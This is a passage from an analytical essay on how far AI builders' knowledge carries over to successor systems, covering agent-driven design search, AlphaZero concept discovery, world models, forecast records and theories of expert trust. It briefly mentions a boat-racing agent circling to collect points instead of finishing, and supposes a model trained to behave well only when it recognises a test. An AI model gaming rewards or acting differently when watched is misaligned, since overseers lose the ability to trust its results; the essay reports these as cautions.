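Other agents' results show why each new setting needs its own test. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) measures the gains from changing the architecture separately from those from tuning settings such as the learning rate. On ordinary text, architecture changes accounted for 81 per cent of the improvement. On molecules written as strings of characters, tuning alone did better than the full agent, though the difference could be due to chance. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tested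 about 100 single changes to an image classifier. The resulting design was strong for its size on small benchmarks but did not match the best designs on ImageNet-1K, a much larger benchmark.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Designs written as code are easy to understand because people can read them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, and its knowledge is stored in millions of weights that people can't read directly. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still find many familiar chess concepts in the network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

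They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as many zeros as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the network's internal numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior one. Such a v represents something that is more present when AlphaZero plays well. For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.

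Fewer than 2 in 100 candidate concepts passed both of the team's tests. The team first trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version with new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

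Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. Each worked on puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
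|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because changes this uneven across 13 concepts imply at least 0.3 by the usual calculation. The gain is probably real but much less certain than the paper suggests.

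It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have become more willing to consider strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think such strong players would be less susceptible to it. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions could have settled the question. The team made this comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters, and random positions helped the network much less. Some of the later puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

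In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This made a later queen sacrifice work. On puzzles for that concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues tried to put the concept into words but warn that their description may be incomplete. The grandmaster could predict some of AlphaZero's moves in new positions although nobody had a complete explanation.

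Builders might learn from a machine-designed model in the same way, by studying many examples of what it does. This would be harder than in chess, where a position gives a quick and fairly clear answer. Outsiders would also need access to the model. Google DeepMind doesn't share AlphaZero's code or games, so other researchers can't repeat this experiment on the same system.

### Thousands of small changes

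Autoresearch added about 20 useful changes in two days. A year at that rate would add more than 3,000, though the rate would probably slow as the easy gains ran out. The hardest case for builders is a successor that improves on today's models through thousands of such changes, none of them important alone.

There are good reasons to think builders' knowledge would still carry over. The changes would be in code, which people can read, switch off and test. An automated search can also log every attempt, including the failures that closed laboratories rarely publish, so a machine-made design could have a better record of its development than a human one. Builders have also made useful forecasts about larger models without being able to fully explain the ones they already had.

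But reading every line isn't enough to understand a design if the lines affect one another. Twenty changes form 190 pairs that might interact, and 3,000 form about 4.5 million. Karpathy's changes mostly added up, but Gundlach and colleagues found that four newer transformer parts together gave a much smaller gain than their separate gains implied. Small effects are also hard to measure. If one change among thousands improves a score by 0.01 points, random differences twenty times as large will hide the effect of removing it. Stockfish's developers can detect tiny gains because they can play tens of thousands of games, but nobody can train a large model that many times.

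The comparison with human designs also leaves out the designer's reasons. When a person adds a part for a reason, such as keeping training stable, the reason is a clue to when the part might stop helping. Agents can write down their reasons too, as the image-classifier agent did for each of its changes, but those reasons may be wrong, and they help people understand the design only if someone reads them.

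Builders could reduce the problem by simplifying the designs that a search finds. David So and colleagues reduced Primer to two changes that gave most of its gains, and gave up some small, unreliable improvements. A laboratory could do the same after each round of a search, or require agents to group related changes into modules that people can each test as a whole. It would have to accept a slightly worse model so that its staff could understand it, which is difficult when competitors don't make the same tradeoff.

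Without such an effort, builders could still train the system at several sizes and predict its loss at the next size, because they can fit a scaling curve without explaining how any part works. Their forecasts would be much weaker if the next version learned from a different kind of data or began to change its weights while in use. The old curve might not apply, and they would have no explanation of the parts to help them work out a new one.

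## Builders' forecasts of what comes next

Some builders have left large laboratories to act on their forecasts about new kinds of system. In March and April 2026, investors put more than $1 billion into each of two companies that plan to build AI that doesn't learn mainly from text. The founders disagree about what should replace learning from text, and other builders expect present methods to be enough. All of these people know how to build AI, so they can't settle what will come next from that knowledge alone.

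### World models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His company, AMI, aims to build "world models", which Fortune (2025) describes as systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions. AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

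Next-token prediction suits text, because a model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A video has far too many possible next frames for that, and much of what differs between them, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree, is both unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, predicts a compressed description instead, as Transformer explains. In a simplified version, an encoder E turns the present scene x and a later scene y into short lists of numbers. A second network, P, predicts the later list from the earlier one, and training reduces the squared distance between prediction and result:

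‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can discard information about the leaves and keep the position of an approaching car. If P also receives a possible action, the system can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

Unlike next-token loss, this loss can be minimized by an encoder that gives every scene the same description. The predictions would then be perfect but useless, so builders have to add something to prevent this. A lower loss can also mean either that the predictions improved or that the encoder discarded more information. Builders could still extrapolate from small experiments, but they would need to use a measure other than this loss, such as a robot's success rate.

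Most engineering skill would carry over to world models, since these also need large training runs. Oliver Cameron, who runs a world-model company, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents" and so have much scaling ahead of them. Knowledge of training recipes for text would matter less, because the most useful data is first-person video of ordinary tasks, which start-ups collect by paying people to wear cameras while they cook. Knowledge of how models respond to written instructions would help least.

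The evidence that language models need replacing for this purpose is mixed. Researchers found that a small GPT trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello formed an internal picture of the board. Others trained transformers to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, but found that the map implied by the models contained many impossible streets. A robot using one version of LeCun's JEPA moved objects it had never seen before. However, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says commercial use could be years away, according to heise online's *World model instead of LLM*.

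### Learning from experience alone

David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, summarises the design as "No pre-training. No imitation." An agent is meant to learn everything from the results of its own actions in a world built to teach it. Sutton, who supervised Silver's doctorate, holds a similar view.

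Silver's team plans to do without a pretrained model. In reasoning models, the pretrained model produced the first right answers that training could reward. AlphaZero didn't need one because even two players moving at random sometimes produce a winner, but random typing almost never produces a working program. The team therefore has to design worlds where an untrained system can succeed early and learn skills that are useful elsewhere.

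Researchers who trained agents to play games know more about this than most builders of language models do, and Silver has hired some of them. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reports that three of the six worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, also used AI in 2025 to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Two others will run computing infrastructure and research engineering, and Google Cloud will supply computing power. So the company is reusing engineering skill and older recipe knowledge. The general scaling method should carry over, but the curves builders have fitted to reinforcement learning so far describe models that had already learned from text.

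Builders' knowledge of how their models behave would carry over least. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that language models pick up an approximation of human values from human writing, which gives builders something to adjust. A system that learned only from its own experience would have no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

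### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now back in an age of research with much bigger computers. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, because they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argues that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and walking, but hardly for mathematics or programming. Since people also learn mathematics and programming well, he infers that they have a better way of learning than models do.

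Sutskever says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't tell which recipe knowledge his company would reuse. He expects small experiments to be enough to prove an idea, and pointed out that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after others had validated it with more and more computation, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever also said that a researcher sometimes has to trust an idea against the data, because a bug may have spoiled the experiment. In such cases he relies on a "top-down belief" based on simplicity, beauty and what he considers correct inspiration from the brain. This kind of taste isn't one of the four kinds of knowledge. It might remain useful after any change of method, but outsiders can judge it only by its results.

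Builders can also draw opposite conclusions from the same failure. When Patel brought up DeepSeek's trouble with networks that judge partial answers, Sutskever said it sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning" and predicted that such networks would be useful.

### One or two missing ideas, or none

Demis Hassabis said in a podcast interview quoted by Transformer that existing techniques might reach human-level AI "with some innovation", and he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 per cent. If the missing idea is an addition to present models, such as continual learning, builders could keep most of their recipes, scaling methods and engineering. His forecast will be hard to score because nobody has defined the difference between "some innovation" and a "big idea".

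Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, thinks current systems lack a symbolic component. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with explicit concepts that the system can rearrange after its release. This would keep nearly all current recipes and add some hand-built structure, contrary to the bitter lesson. In an early demonstration, the system proposed a 3D-printed sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, but a reporter for Transformer got something similar from an ordinary language model.

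Builders who expect present methods to suffice may mean that language models will reach human-level ability directly, in which case all four kinds of knowledge would stay useful. They may instead mean that language models will become good enough at research to invent their own successor, as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki seems to expect when he writes of models that improve themselves. Builders would then know the process that produced the successor better than the successor itself. Marblestone thinks language models could invent their successor but doubts that they will soon, because he expects them to struggle to move beyond their own paradigm.

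### Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI, where he will lead research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* reports that he had been one of three leaders of Google's Gemini models and that Google had brought him back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal. The publication Transformer took the move as a hint that even an inventor of the transformer architecture is looking beyond it.

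The appointment shows that OpenAI places a high value on better architectures and expects Shazeer's judgment to help find them, but not that he or the company has a replacement for the transformer. Architecture research also includes improving the transformer's parts, as Shazeer did with the gated feed-forward network. Hiring him also took a leader away from a competitor while OpenAI was preparing to go public. A new design from his group that beat a well-tuned transformer at several model sizes would be much better evidence of a replacement.

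### Predictions that can now be checked

None of these programmes has settled the dispute, but some older predictions have reached their target dates. The table includes three from the graded list *2025 in AI predictions* and two that earlier sections describe in more detail.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 team, early in training | GPT-4's final loss | Performance of a known method | Very accurate |
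| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Speed | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau, before 2025 | 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | Speed | False |
| Victor Taelin, before 2025 | His own company will have human-level AI by the end of 2025 | Speed and method | False |
| Ilya Sutskever, November 2024 | The age of scaling is over, and the field needs a new idea | Method | Partly right |
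| Haohai Sun of MiniMax, October 2025 | The engineering problems of linear attention are solvable | Method | Right within nine months |

Musk runs an AI company but isn't a builder in the strict sense, and Taelin was working on a different approach from that of the large laboratories. The list is also too small and hand-picked to give a success rate. Bold predictions on social media are easy to find, whereas laboratories rarely publish the routine forecasts they use to plan their work. But the two clear successes came from people who were already testing the system in question, while the clear failures were predictions of spectacular results by a set date.

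In late 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their next models were falling short of expectations, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. All three companies were shifting their focus from pretraining to fine-tuning and extra computation when models are used. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* reported that Sam Altman appeared to deny that OpenAI would slow down. Sparks (2024) concluded from the reports in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that explosive growth "may be coming to an end".

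That forecast was wrong about speed. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 41 per cent a year later. The builders' reports were largely right about method, since post-training did become a bigger source of progress. It is less certain whether pretraining had stopped growing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's best guess is that by early 2026 no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it stresses that it is very unsure. Sutskever himself told Patel that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

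The builders' forecasts about method succeeded partly because they described the builders' own plans. A laboratory that has decided to spend more on reinforcement learning can easily predict that it will do so. Such a forecast is useful information about its next model, but gives little reason to trust the same people's forecasts about an invention nobody has made yet.

Sutskever also changed his description of the past. In 2024 he called the 2010s "the age of scaling", but a year later he called nearly the same years the age of research. He may have had different events in mind, but labels this flexible make it hard to say what would count against his forecast.

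### The case against trusting insiders

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that people should stop deferring to insiders about the future of AI, citing the sudden change of opinion about pretraining. They also pointed to self-driving cars, where insiders had been too optimistic for most of a decade.

Narayanan and colleagues found only weak reasons to think insiders might nevertheless know better. Companies see unreleased models, but with so many competitors near the frontier, some of them quite open, they put this advantage at "at most a few months", which would matter little in a three-year forecast. They also gave technical expertise little weight, because universities have it too and most AI forecasts are crude trend extrapolations that don't require it. In their view, business and social conditions matter at least as much, and builders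 tend to neglect them. They saw a strong reason to distrust insiders' predictions, because insiders profit from them.

Narayanan and colleagues' examples have held up unevenly. Their self-driving example still works. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, but in October 2026 LeCun could still say that nobody had built a car that drives itself everywhere. They were also right that it was too early to declare model scaling dead.

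Their forecast for reinforcement learning was less accurate. They saw limits like those that had ended an earlier wave of enthusiasm, but reinforcement learning has since become central to model training, though its gains still carry over unevenly between subjects. They also noted that reasoning models did badly as agents. In their test of reproducing research code, the best agent scored 38 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 24 per cent with o1-mini. They correctly suspected that builders hadn't yet trained reasoning models with feedback from tools, and called this a relatively straightforward problem. Builders now do such training routinely, and agents write most of Anthropic's code.

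The essay's timing also tests its claim about private information. Willison (2024) recommended it on 19 December. Later that month OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. TIME described a growing gulf between what insiders saw and what the public was told. Knowing results a few months early may help little in guessing how good models will be in three years, but at that moment it was enough for an insider to know that progress had not stalled.

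### How outside forecasters did

If Narayanan and colleagues are right that forecasting mostly means extrapolating trends, people outside the laboratories should be able to do it well. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, so they were closer to interested juniors than to outsiders.

| Measure | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result |
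|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters predicted most of the test results well but revenue badly. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence that someone's ten-year forecast is right.

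In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants that compared experts with superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The experts specialised in several kinds of global risk, so this doesn't directly test AI builders. The institute's current panels have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Their median date for human-level AI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November 2025, Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.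 Even the end of that range comes before both medians, although the definitions differ.

Other outsiders expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then become superhuman during 2027. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they described. At that rate, the first 21 months of the scenario would take about 32 months, which moves the start of the automation from the beginning of 2027 to the end. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they predicted, and most of their predictions about what AI agents would be like were on schedule.

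The authors graded their own predictions, and their overall score depends on how they combined the results. Averaging all the predictions, nearly half of which concerned computing power, would have given 75 per cent. A reply at Second Thoughts explains that their score for how much AI speeds up research was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level. The scenario also wasn't exactly a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of its authors, says its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that they added details they knew were individually unlikely.

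In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the years up to 2026 that was right about much of what followed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His date for AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy was three years too late, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive.

Nearly all these forecasts are about how fast AI will improve, and they predict a score, a revenue figure or a date. Outsiders have a respectable record against builders on such forecasts. There is very little evidence about which group can better predict whether a world model or an agent without pretraining will work, because hardly anyone has asked both groups such questions and scored the answers.

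### Private information and commercial incentive

Private information is a reason to give insiders more weight, and commercial incentive is a reason to give them less. The effect of both depends on what the insider says. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that larger training runs will or won't keep paying off. An executive who sells the resulting models would publicly say they will with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.80 if it is false, and would otherwise say the opposite. Hearing the optimistic statement should raise the listener's confidence only slightly, to

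0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54 per cent

The pessimistic statement should lower the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent. The executive knows the same things in both cases, but the pessimistic statement is much more informative because it goes against the company's interest.

The employees who admitted disappointing results in 2024 deserved more attention than the executives who denied a slowdown, because the employees were speaking against their own interests. Hassabis's even odds also deserve some weight, since his company sells language models. So does LeCun's concession, reported in IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, that these models do very well at programming and mathematics, because his company depends on their limits.

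Founders of rival companies have incentives too. Narayanan and colleagues noted that Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money, but had reason to doubt it once he had to persuade investors that a company with less computing power could compete. LeBrun predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company "to raise funding". But the need for money may not have produced these founders' beliefs. LeCun argued for his approach for decades before he had a company to finance, and Silver learned his from Sutton as a student. People with unusual convictions are more likely to start companies, so investors mostly hear from founders who were already convinced.

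How long private information stays valuable depends on what it is about. AI Futures Project estimates that the gap between the leading American companies is no more than two months, which supports Narayanan and colleagues' view of ordinary progress. An unpublished method could stay private for longer. Sutskever expects that once somebody releases a successor that learns as people do, competitors will see that it is possible but not how it works. Until then, the private information may be only a hypothesis. When Patel asked what his company would do differently, Sutskever said he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were "indeed promising or not".

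## When a builder's judgment about successors deserves deference

Deferring to a builder means accepting their judgment because of who they are, without checking their reasons. Most people have no other option when a claim is technical enough, but builders' forecasting record is too limited to show whether they deserve this trust on new methods. However, philosophers and psychologists have studied when a layperson can reasonably trust an expert, and management researchers have studied what happened to engineers' knowledge when an industry's technology changed.

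### How a novice can choose between experts

Experts sometimes disagree about a question that a layperson cannot settle. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls trying to settle it extremely unpromising for the layperson, because training gives the experts a significant edge. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how the layperson, or novice, could judge the experts instead. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past record.

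Arguments can help a little even when the novice can't follow them. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that practised debaters can seem better informed than they are.

Agreement from other experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. The novice should multiply the odds of H by

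[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

If the odds start out even and X is four times as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false, X's belief raises the probability of H to 80 per cent. An equally reliable and fully independent Y who also believes H raises it to 94 per cent. But if Y agrees with X 40 per cent of the time whether H is true or false, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80 per cent. Goldman adds that people in one field commonly share influences even when they don't influence each other. Several builders who all rely on the same published scaling study therefore add little to what the study shows.

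As evidence of bias, Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits and 5 per cent of those sponsored by companies. Companies may also have chosen to study their most promising drugs, so the gap doesn't measure bias exactly.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone will later be able to check some claims that only an expert can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. A builder's forecast of a benchmark score can be checked in the same way. But a good record on present systems may not extend to a successor. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post, suggests that when an expert has no record, people should look at how the expert reaches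 judgments, which also helps them estimate how far the expert's skill generalises.

### What makes experience reliable

Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two main conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

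Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions and could detect some infections before blood tests did. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did not meet both, and Philip Tetlock found that their forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that this claim is too general. They cite a review that found real expertise in astronomers, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance in stockbrokers and intelligence analysts.

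The same person can also be skilled at some tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Professionals and observers have trouble seeing where the skill ends, and confidence is a poor guide because success at short-term tasks can make people overconfident about long-term ones. A builder can learn within weeks whether a prediction of training loss was right, but may wait years to check a prediction about a system two generations ahead.

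Even a good environment doesn't prepare people for everything in it. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who face a fire in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. Years of ordinary fires give them no chance to learn how such a building behaves. A successor system may put builders in a similar position.

Builders also calculate, while Kahneman and Klein are mainly concerned with intuition. But they accept a similar condition for replacing judgment with a formula: changing conditions must be unlikely to make the formula obsolete. A scaling law fitted to transformers meets this condition for the next transformer but may not for a different kind of system.

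### Learning by doing and by talking

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish experts by what they can do. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to a field, while people with interactional expertise can discuss the work intelligently with those who do it but can't do it themselves. Managers of large scientific projects often have what Collins and Evans call referred expertise. They have contributed to a related field, so they know what such work involves, even though they couldn't do the work they now direct.

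Nobody has full contributory expertise in a system that doesn't exist yet. The people who have run small versions come closest. A builder of language models who talks about world models is relying mostly on referred expertise, which helps them judge whether a large project is well run but is much less help in predicting how the system will behave. Outsiders with interactional expertise, such as well-informed journalists, can find out which experiments a builder's claim depends on and explain them.

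Collins and Evans also report that, in the short term, scientists just outside a specialty are often more certain of its results than the specialists are, because they hear simplified accounts. If the same is true in AI, a senior researcher's certainty about another team's method should carry less weight than that team's doubts.

### Changes that destroy competence

In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson divided major technological changes into two groups. Competence-enhancing changes build on what firms in an industry already know, while competence-destroying changes require new skills and knowledge. In a later paper, *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, they hypothesised that newcomers would start the standard designs that follow a competence-destroying change, and established firms those that follow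 a competence-enhancing one. The industries they studied included cement and minicomputers.

This division misses changes that look small but ruin leading firms. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explain these by separating knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts work together. A change can affect either, both or neither. The table gives their examples and a possible AI counterpart for each, though the boundaries between the types of change are matters of degree.

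| Type of change | Ideas behind the parts | Links between parts | Older example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Same | Same | A better blade for a ceiling fan | A larger transformer |
| Modular | New | Same | Digital instead of analogue telephone dialling | Linear attention in place of full attention |
| Architectural | Same | New | A portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans | A transformer whose weights change in use |
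| Radical | New | New | Central air conditioning | An agent that learns only from experience |

Architectural changes cause trouble because firms stop examining what they know about the links between parts. Once a fan design has settled, the motor and blade teams know whom to talk to, what to ignore and which solutions usually work. When the links change, the teams still recognise every part, so they may think they understand the new product, whereas a radical change would make it obvious that they need to learn.

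Henderson and Clark describe a car manufacturer that used its traditional methods to design an engine hood in a new, thinner steel. In tests, the hood vibrated with the engine. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody knew quite why, so nobody could tell that they would fail with the new steel.

Their main evidence comes from makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuits on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. They collected costs and sales for every product development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed over 100 people. The basic technology hardly changed, but manufacturers rearranged its parts in four waves, and a new entrant took the lead in each. In the first wave, they moved the mask from direct contact with the wafer to a small distance above it. This reduced damage, but light spread out in the gap and blurred the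 pattern, so the machine also had to control the gap.

The leader changed in all four waves, which is striking, but Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of what they wanted to study. Their evidence therefore can't show how often leading firms fail in general. It also concerns who led the market, not whose forecasts were right.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

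AI builders have had similar trouble getting familiar parts to work together. Rotary position encoding hurt Moonshot AI's hybrid model, and the optimiser held back Zhipu AI's latent attention. A builder's past experience with every part of a system is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Builders also can't fully explain some of the parts they use, such as gated networks, which is another reason for caution.

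The comparison is weaker on how quickly companies learn. After rivals brought out small copiers, Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share in that time. Several AI laboratories released their own reasoning models within a year of OpenAI's o1, though some could copy DeepSeek's recipe.

New AI companies are also often run by experienced builders, such as David Silver and Ilya Sutskever. If one of their companies overtook Google or OpenAI, an established firm would have lost its lead, as in Henderson and Clark's account, but this would hardly show that outsiders understood AI better than builders. In that account, much of the obsolete knowledge is held in a firm's habits and lines of communication, which people can leave behind when they change jobs.

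### Four claims about a successor

Builders have the best case for deference when they estimate training cost. That cost depends on the number of operations, the price of chip time and the time lost to faults, and builders get precise feedback on all three. Much of their engineering skill would also survive a change of method, but they need to know the new design to estimate its cost. A builder who had assumed the usual training time per token for Tandon and colleagues' model, which learns during use, could have underestimated its pretraining time by a factor of more than three. Until somebody has run a small version of a new design, a builder's estimate mainly shows how much the laboratory is willing to spend. That is still useful, since the builder knows the laboratory's plans, but outsiders can rarely check such estimates afterwards because closed laboratories seldom publish their costs.

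Benchmark scores provide quick feedback and a public record, but they depend on how training turns into measured ability, which can change. Reinforcement learning, for example, needed a different kind of curve than pretraining did. Outsiders have forecast benchmark scores well by following trends, so a builder's advantage may be small without results from the new system. A forecast based on several small versions of the successor deserves considerable trust. If the builder has only earlier models to go on, its forecast is the same kind of trend forecast that outsiders make, although it may use more recent data.

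A builder's claim that present safety training will work on a successor deserves much less deference, because it depends on behavioural knowledge. Such knowledge can fail to carry over even when the base model stays the same, as happened between DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

Feedback about safety can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected them. His predictions came true, and he grew more confident. Something similar could happen if safety training taught a model to behave well only when it recognised a test. Its builders would grow more confident in a failed method with every test the model passed.

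Builders may still know more than anyone else about whether safety training will work, because they know the method and have access to the model, but that doesn't make their judgment reliable. An outsider can reasonably defer to them on how the training works and how it has failed before without accepting their assurances about a kind of system nobody has tested.

Builders deserve little deference about a successor's effect on society. That effect depends on laws, prices and the choices of millions of people, and forecasters must wait years to learn whether they were right. Predicting it is similar to the long-term political forecasting at which Tetlock's experts did no better than newspaper readers. Builders can still contribute an important part of the forecast by estimating what the system is likely to be able to do.

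Other people have contributory expertise on the rest. Collins and Evans discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their land. The farmers knew a great deal about their sheep and how rainwater behaved on the hills, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Teachers or nurses may similarly know how an AI system would change their work, even if they know nothing about how developers trained it.

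### A break-even calculation

A simple example shows how the chance of a change in methods affects the choice between a builder and an outsider. All the accuracy figures in it are invented. Suppose a builder's answers to a certain kind of question are right 90 per cent of the time if present methods persist and 55 per cent if they change. An outsider is right 65 per cent of the time either way. If p is the probability that methods persist, the builder is the better guide when

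0.90p + 0.55(1 − p) > 0.65

which means p must exceed 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29 per cent. More generally, if the builder's two accuracies are b and c and the outsider's is o, with o between c and b, the break-even probability is

p* = (o − c) / (b − c)

The probability of persistence, p, affects the choice only if the builder would be less accurate than the outsider after a change. The more the builder's accuracy would drop, the more likely persistence has to be to justify deferring to the builder.

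| Builder's accuracy if methods change | Points below the outsider | Builder is the better guide if persistence is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 29% |
| 50% | 15 | 38% |
| 40% | 25 | 50% |
| 30% | 35 | 58% |

On a yes-or-no question, accuracy below 50 per cent means the builder's experience is misleading. The result also depends heavily on the outsider's accuracy. If the outsider were right 75 per cent of the time instead of 65, the break-even point in the first row would rise from 29 to 57 per cent.

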